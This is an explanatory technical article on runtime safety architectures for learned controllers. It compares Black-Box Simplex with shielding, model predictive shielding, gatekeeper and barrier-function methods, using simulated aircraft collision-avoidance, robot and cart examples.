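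In millions of simulated encounters, the networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, but they can still cause collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to find starting positions that lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flew straight, and usually found a failure in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear, and the networks turned it back into the other's path. Such failures are rare enough for ordinary testing to miss, with about 17 in 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude.

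Sheikhi and colleagues used the networks in an even harder setting. The designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, but here each aircraft runs the networks against every other aircraft and follows the advice about the nearest one. A real F-16 must also roll before it can turn, which delays its response. To build a backup plan, the lookahead baseline controller simulates the flight with the networks and the aircraft model until it reaches a safe ending.

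The researchers compared this arrangement with the original system, in which the networks override the autopilot directly. Distances in the table are in feet, and a horizontal distance under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Circle diameter | Closest distance, original system | Distance required by the decision module | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
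| 3 | 90,000 | 175 | 1,500 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 5,342 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 70,000 | 277 | 1,500, 1,000 or 500 | met in all three runs |
| 15 | 90,000 | collision | 1,500 | 1,500.5 |

The three-aircraft case is the clearest evidence for the architecture, because networks that fail on their own succeed when a checker screens their plans. With four aircraft, both the original Simplex and Black-Box Simplex are safe, but the original makes the aircraft swing wide of each other. Black-Box Simplex stays closer to the autopilot's direct routes because it intervenes only when it has no safe plan that starts with the autopilot's command.

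To change the safety rule in the seven-aircraft runs, the researchers only had to change one number in the decision module, and the aircraft passed closer together when the rule allowed it. The original system would have needed new tables and retrained networks for the same change. With 15 aircraft, the group flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft is enough only because the simulated aircraft match the decision module's model exactly.

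### When an aircraft's plan can end

The decision module accepts an aircraft plan only if every aircraft stays within the limits of the model, for example by not stalling, and keeps the required distance from the others. During the plan's last several seconds, every aircraft's roll angle must also be under 15 degrees and the distance between every pair must be growing.

This ending is better than the robots' rule about crossing paths. At constant velocity, the squared distance between two aircraft after time t is

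|p + tv|² = |p|² + 2t(p·v) + t²|v|².

Unless the aircraft have the same velocity, this is a parabola that opens upwards. It falls until the closest approach and then rises, so once the distance starts to grow, it never shrinks again. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, a study of collision measures for ships, aircraft and other vehicles. The aircraft rule would have caught the two robots on parallel lines, because the distance between them was shrinking when their plan ended.

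But the proof requires constant velocity, and a banked aircraft changes direction. In a steady level turn, the turning rate is g tan φ / V, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, φ the roll angle and V the speed. At 15 degrees and the simulated speed of 807 feet per second, this is about 0.6 degrees per second. An aircraft that held this angle would fly a full circle in about ten minutes, and could turn back towards an aircraft it had been moving away from.

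Sheikhi and colleagues say only that the aircraft will not collide if they continue "straight and level". For the rule to be sound, the plan's last command should level the wings, and the decision module should simulate the flight until the wings are level before it applies the test.

### Is the check fast enough?

The researchers report that their Python simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. They do not give the time for a complete check of 15 aircraft. As a rough estimate, one processor core can simulate 2 × 55 = 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft in the two seconds between decisions, or about 7 seconds for each of 15 aircraft.

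A seven-second plan is probably too short. If all 15 aircraft start on the 90,000-foot circle, facing the centre, and turn the same way at 3 degrees per second, they keep getting closer together until they have turned about 71 degrees, which takes 24 seconds. They then need several more seconds of nearly level flight to satisfy the end condition. A 30-second plan would take one core about 8 seconds to simulate, four times the time allowed.

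This is a problem with the implementation more than with the method. Five cores, each simulating three aircraft, could finish in under two seconds, and compiled code might be faster still. The aircraft would not be endangered by late checks, but if every check were late, they would keep flying their initial circles and never cross.

Both case studies are simulations, though researchers have tested some related methods on real hardware. The aircraft results come from a handful of symmetrical encounters at one speed and altitude, without wind or sensor error. The researchers compared Black-Box Simplex only with the neural networks running on their own and, for the robots, with a version of Black-Box Simplex without blending. They did not run classic Simplex or another backup method on the same tasks, so the results cannot show whether Black-Box Simplex interferes less with the mission than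 those methods do.

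## How it compares with shielding and other backup methods

Black-Box Simplex closely resembles some methods from reinforcement learning, in which software learns to control a machine by trial and error, guided by a reward. These methods are also meant to let a learned controller act freely until its next action would be dangerous. They differ mainly in how much engineers work out beforehand and how much a program checks while the machine runs.

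### Shields computed in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original shield for reinforcement learning. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. A rule might require that a water tank never fall below one litre, or that a valve stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The engineers also supply a model of the machine's surroundings with a finite number of states. The model can be rough, but it has to allow for everything the real system might do.

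A program then treats safety as a game. In each turn the environment moves and the controller responds, and the controller loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can keep the system safe forever.

The shield must be correct, which means it keeps the system in the winning region, and it must interfere as little as possible. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the learner's choices only when they are unsafe. It works during and after training. For the cart at (10, 4), with whole-number accelerations, the list would contain −2 and −1. After −1 the cart can still stop at 18, but after 0 even full braking takes it to the wall at 20.

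A shield can also respond to what the environment has done, which a stored list of commands cannot. On the icy track described earlier, a shield would let the cart cross the ice and then brake based on its new speed, whereas Black-Box Simplex would stop it before the ice.

Shielding requires a lot of computation beforehand. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce it by modeling only what is relevant to the safety rules. This helps less when many machines can collide with each other. For 15 aircraft, a grid with only ten values each for every aircraft's two horizontal coordinates and heading would have 10⁴⁵ cells.

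### Simulating the recovery instead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids computing the whole winning region. Before each action, a program simulates one step under the learned controller and then up to N steps under a backup controller. The learned action goes ahead if the simulated machine reaches a set of states known to be safe without breaking a limit on the way. If it doesn't, or if the simulation runs out of time, the backup controller acts.

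The backup controller has one part that tries to bring the machine to a safe resting point and another that holds it there. Only the holding part needs a proof. The recovery part can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the simulation checks its behavior. For a running robot, the network might learn to slow the robot to a standstill, and a simple controller would then keep it upright. The robot seldom has to stop completely, because the main learned controller takes over again as soon as its actions pass the check.

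The contribution of Black-Box Simplex, which appeared in 2021, was to combine two existing ideas, an unverified recovery controller and a stored safe plan, in a way that works for controllers of any design. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* describes earlier vehicle planners that kept a return plan in case the next optimisation failed, but these planners worked only with model-predictive control.

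Black-Box Simplex stores the commands it has checked, so they are still available if the backup controller later fails. Model predictive shielding does not keep the recovery it has simulated. It runs the backup controller again and relies on getting the same result. This is reasonable for a repeatable controller and the exact, deterministic model that Bastani assumes, but a planner that crashed or gave a different answer the second time would break the guarantee.

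The gatekeeper method also keeps its last safe plan. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) places it between a machine's planner and its low-level controller. Gatekeeper builds trajectories that follow the planner until some switching time and then follow a backup into a known safe set. It tries many switching times, and the original program commits to the latest one that is safe. If none is safe, the machine keeps following the trajectory it already committed to.

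Gatekeeper is fast because it searches over a single number. In a simulated formation flight around obstacles and weapon ranges, Agrawal and Panagou found near-optimal trajectories in about 1% of the time a standard optimiser took. They also proved that, when performance is measured by deviation from the planner's trajectory, a gatekeeper trajectory's total deviation exceeds the lowest possible by at most the deviation it accumulates after the switch.

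All four methods depend on a sound model and correctly stated safety limits. The table compares the rest.

| Method | What else must be trusted | Computed in advance | Checked at runtime | What replaces a rejected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shield | The program that solves the game | The winning region | Whether the action stays in the region | A safe action |
| Model predictive shielding | The simulator, the safe set and the controller that holds the machine there | The safe set and that controller | Whether one action followed by the backup reaches the safe set | The backup controller's current command |
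| gatekeeper | The simulator, the safe set and the controller that holds the machine there | The safe set and that controller | Whether any of several switching times leads safely to the set | The rest of the last committed trajectory |
| Black-Box Simplex | The decision module, including its rule for how a plan may end | A first plan and the end rule | Whether the proposed plan is safe and ends correctly | The next command of the last accepted plan |

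### Does Black-Box Simplex still need a safe set?

Every plan that Black-Box Simplex correctly accepts ends in a safe set, although a known safe set is not part of its definitions. After the machine finishes such a plan, it repeats the last command forever, and every state it could then enter is admissible. These states form a set that the machine never leaves while it repeats that command. Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper require this kind of set.

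The architecture therefore moves the safe set into the decision module's end condition. For the cart, the set contains every state with zero speed and a position below 20. For the robots and aircraft, the researchers tried to describe the set with rules about paths and distances. The gap in the printed rule for the robots is a mistake in that description.

This still saves work compared with classic Simplex. A classic decision module for the cart needs the formula for stopping distance, but the black-box version uses simulation instead and only has to recognise a stationary cart. Model predictive shielding saves the same work.

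Black-Box Simplex is more restrictive in one respect, because its plans end in a fixed command, which can't keep a machine balanced against disturbances. To balance a pole on a cart, Bastani uses a controller that reacts to the pole's movements, and computes a region where the controller provably keeps the pole up. The proof requires the machine's equations to be polynomials. When they aren't, he approximates them with polynomials, which he considers accurate enough in practice, but the formal guarantee no longer applies.

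A program can also look for a safe set while the machine runs. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, consider dangers a machine cannot recover from, such as a crash. If the machine can return from a new state to the safe one it just left, the new state must be safe too. Their program therefore simulates each action and searches for a way back. The action and the return path form a loop the machine could repeat forever, so the loop is a safe set. The Black-Box Simplex paper mentions plans that repeat several final commands instead of one, which would allow such loops, but does not develop the idea.

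Pflueger and Everett tested the method on a simulated robot among 15 obstacles, with up to three million checks per experiment. The program never classified an unsafe action as safe. When the robot had to return very close to its previous state, the program wrongly rejected 264,064 safe actions. Doubling the permitted distance cut these errors to 27,974. But a loop that ends only near its starting state might drift when repeated. The method also needs one state known to be safe at the start.

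### What a weak backup costs

Suppose the cart is at (10, 4), the advanced controller requests −1, and the lookahead baseline controller can brake only at −1. The proposed plan takes the cart through positions 14, 17 and 19 to 20, so the decision module rejects it and applies the stored −2. A shield with a complete list of recoverable states would allow the request, since the cart can brake harder afterwards. As with the faulty backup plan described earlier, the weak planner reduces the cart's progress by at most two units and does not make it unsafe.

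Model predictive shielding would run the same test with this backup and also reject the request. A longer search could allow it. If the advanced controller's planned commands are −1 and then −2, gatekeeper can simulate both before switching to the weak backup, which brings the cart to rest at 18. Gatekeeper must then keep the −2 in its committed trajectory, even if the advanced controller outputs a different command at (14, 3), because the weak backup alone would hit the wall from there.

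In Black-Box Simplex, the lookahead baseline controller could also simulate the advanced controller for a few steps before braking, because it may propose any sequence that starts with the requested command. A wrong prediction of the advanced controller's later commands would not make the plan unsafe, because the decision module checks and stores the planned commands themselves.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the longer search helps. The review compares gatekeeper with model predictive shielding and backup control barrier functions, but does not include Black-Box Simplex. Panagou co-wrote both the review and the gatekeeper paper.

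A control barrier function h gives each state a safety score that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. A controller then has to satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The score may fall while it is high, but it must stop falling when it reaches zero. Finding a suitable h is difficult for machines with limited acceleration or steering. The backup version obtains one by simulating a backup controller and taking the smallest safety margin along its path. It then applies the permitted command closest to the requested one, so it adjusts commands instead of handing control to the backup.

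Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper accepts the original controller's command in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided both use the same backup and gatekeeper's search includes the one-step switch. Under the same conditions, gatekeeper also accepts the command in every state where backup control barrier functions leave it unchanged, except possibly at the edge of that set of states.

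They also ran three simulated studies. The first mapped the states in which each method intervenes for a simple robot near a round obstacle, and gatekeeper intervened in a visibly smaller area. The other two measured average performance over five trials each.

| Task | Method | Time under the original controller | Reached goal | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
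| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Motorway | Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Motorway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

In the hallway, an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot can shelter in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding or the barrier function, the robot returns to the pocket whenever the obstacle approaches. With gatekeeper, it waits for one pass, then leaves once it can still switch safely to the backup later. On the motorway, the car's own lane is clear, but the backup is a lane change past another vehicle. Shielding and the barrier function, which have short lookahead, make the car change lanes unnecessarily. Testing the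 switching times in parallel reduced gatekeeper's hallway computing time to 1.30 milliseconds without changing its behaviour.

Both tasks favour a method that looks further ahead, and five trials is a small sample. Kim and colleagues also note that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if its search is too short or too coarse. The results suggest that a Black-Box Simplex planner that starts its escape immediately after the requested command would interrupt the mission more often than one that also considers later escapes.

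### Recent tests of related designs

Four further studies show how advance computation, runtime checking and performance trade off. They all test related designs, not Black-Box Simplex itself.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used classic Simplex to keep a wheeled Husky robot within one metre of its path. To find where the backup controller could recover, they ran 1,190,700 simulations on random paths. Within the region they chose, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres. They then ran 480 simulated tests of eight controllers, including a deliberately undertrained one. On a track with square corners, the undertrained controller strayed up to 2.753 metres on its own and up to 0.936 metres with Simplex.

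The robot stayed within its limit, but it exceeded the calculated maximum because the random paths had not included such sharp turns. A runtime check that simulated the corner ahead could avoid this error. Simplex also reduced the fully trained controller's average speed on this track from 0.730 to 0.492 metres per second, partly because the backup kept control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch. The team also drove a real Husky with the system, but published only a video of that run and no measurements.

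In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a verified baseline controller and a modest safe region, which the software extends while the machine runs. If the advanced controller is about to leave the region, the software tries to prove that the baseline controller could also recover from the state outside it. A successful proof enlarges the region permanently. Black-Box Simplex, by contrast, checks a new plan in every cycle and keeps no record of which states were safe.

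On simulated versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks, the first laps needed many proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, each new proof took less than a second, and a check without a new proof took about 10 milliseconds. Proving larger areas at once cut the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803 over 15,000 cycles. But more of these proofs failed, and the baseline controller intervened 268 times instead of 123.

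Maderbacher and colleagues can also repair the baseline controller with short command sequences, which they verify before use, much as Black-Box Simplex verifies its plans. Each sequence must lead back to the known region or into a safe loop. The search for repairs took 4 hours for ten laps of the Spielberg track and 18 hours for Silverstone, so they recommend running it in a simulator before the car is on the road.

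In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) checked barrier functions that were neural networks, a setting they describe as similar to that of Black-Box Simplex. For a simulated satellite approaching another, a standard tool failed to verify one of these networks within two hours. A monitor that checked only the states the satellite could reach in the next 20 seconds took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the control interval of 100 milliseconds.

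The monitor uses limits on the controller's future commands instead of predicting them, so it must consider every command within those limits. The region it checks therefore grows as it looks further ahead. For the network that the standard tool could not handle, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 test runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. Black-Box Simplex checks only one plan at a time, which keeps the region smaller. The monitor also only raises an alarm, so the satellite would need a separate backup to respond.

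These three designs assume that engineers can already describe how the machine moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield that learns this from experience, using statistical models that also estimate their uncertainty. The shield allows an action only if the backup controller would very probably bring the machine back to a known safe set. Engineers still have to supply the backup controller and the safe set.

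By the end of training, the shield prevented all safety violations on the ten simulated tasks, although some had occurred earlier, before the models were accurate. It scored higher than model predictive shielding in one obstacle course (22.9 against −1.82), even though model predictive shielding had the exact equations of motion, but lower in a task that involved moving a cart while balancing a pole (30.7 against 43.2).

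The hardest task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward without falling. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the shield overrode the learned controller at every step. Goodall attributes this to the limits of the backup controller and the small size of the safe set, and notes that verifying large safe sets for robots with such complex ground contact is still an open problem.
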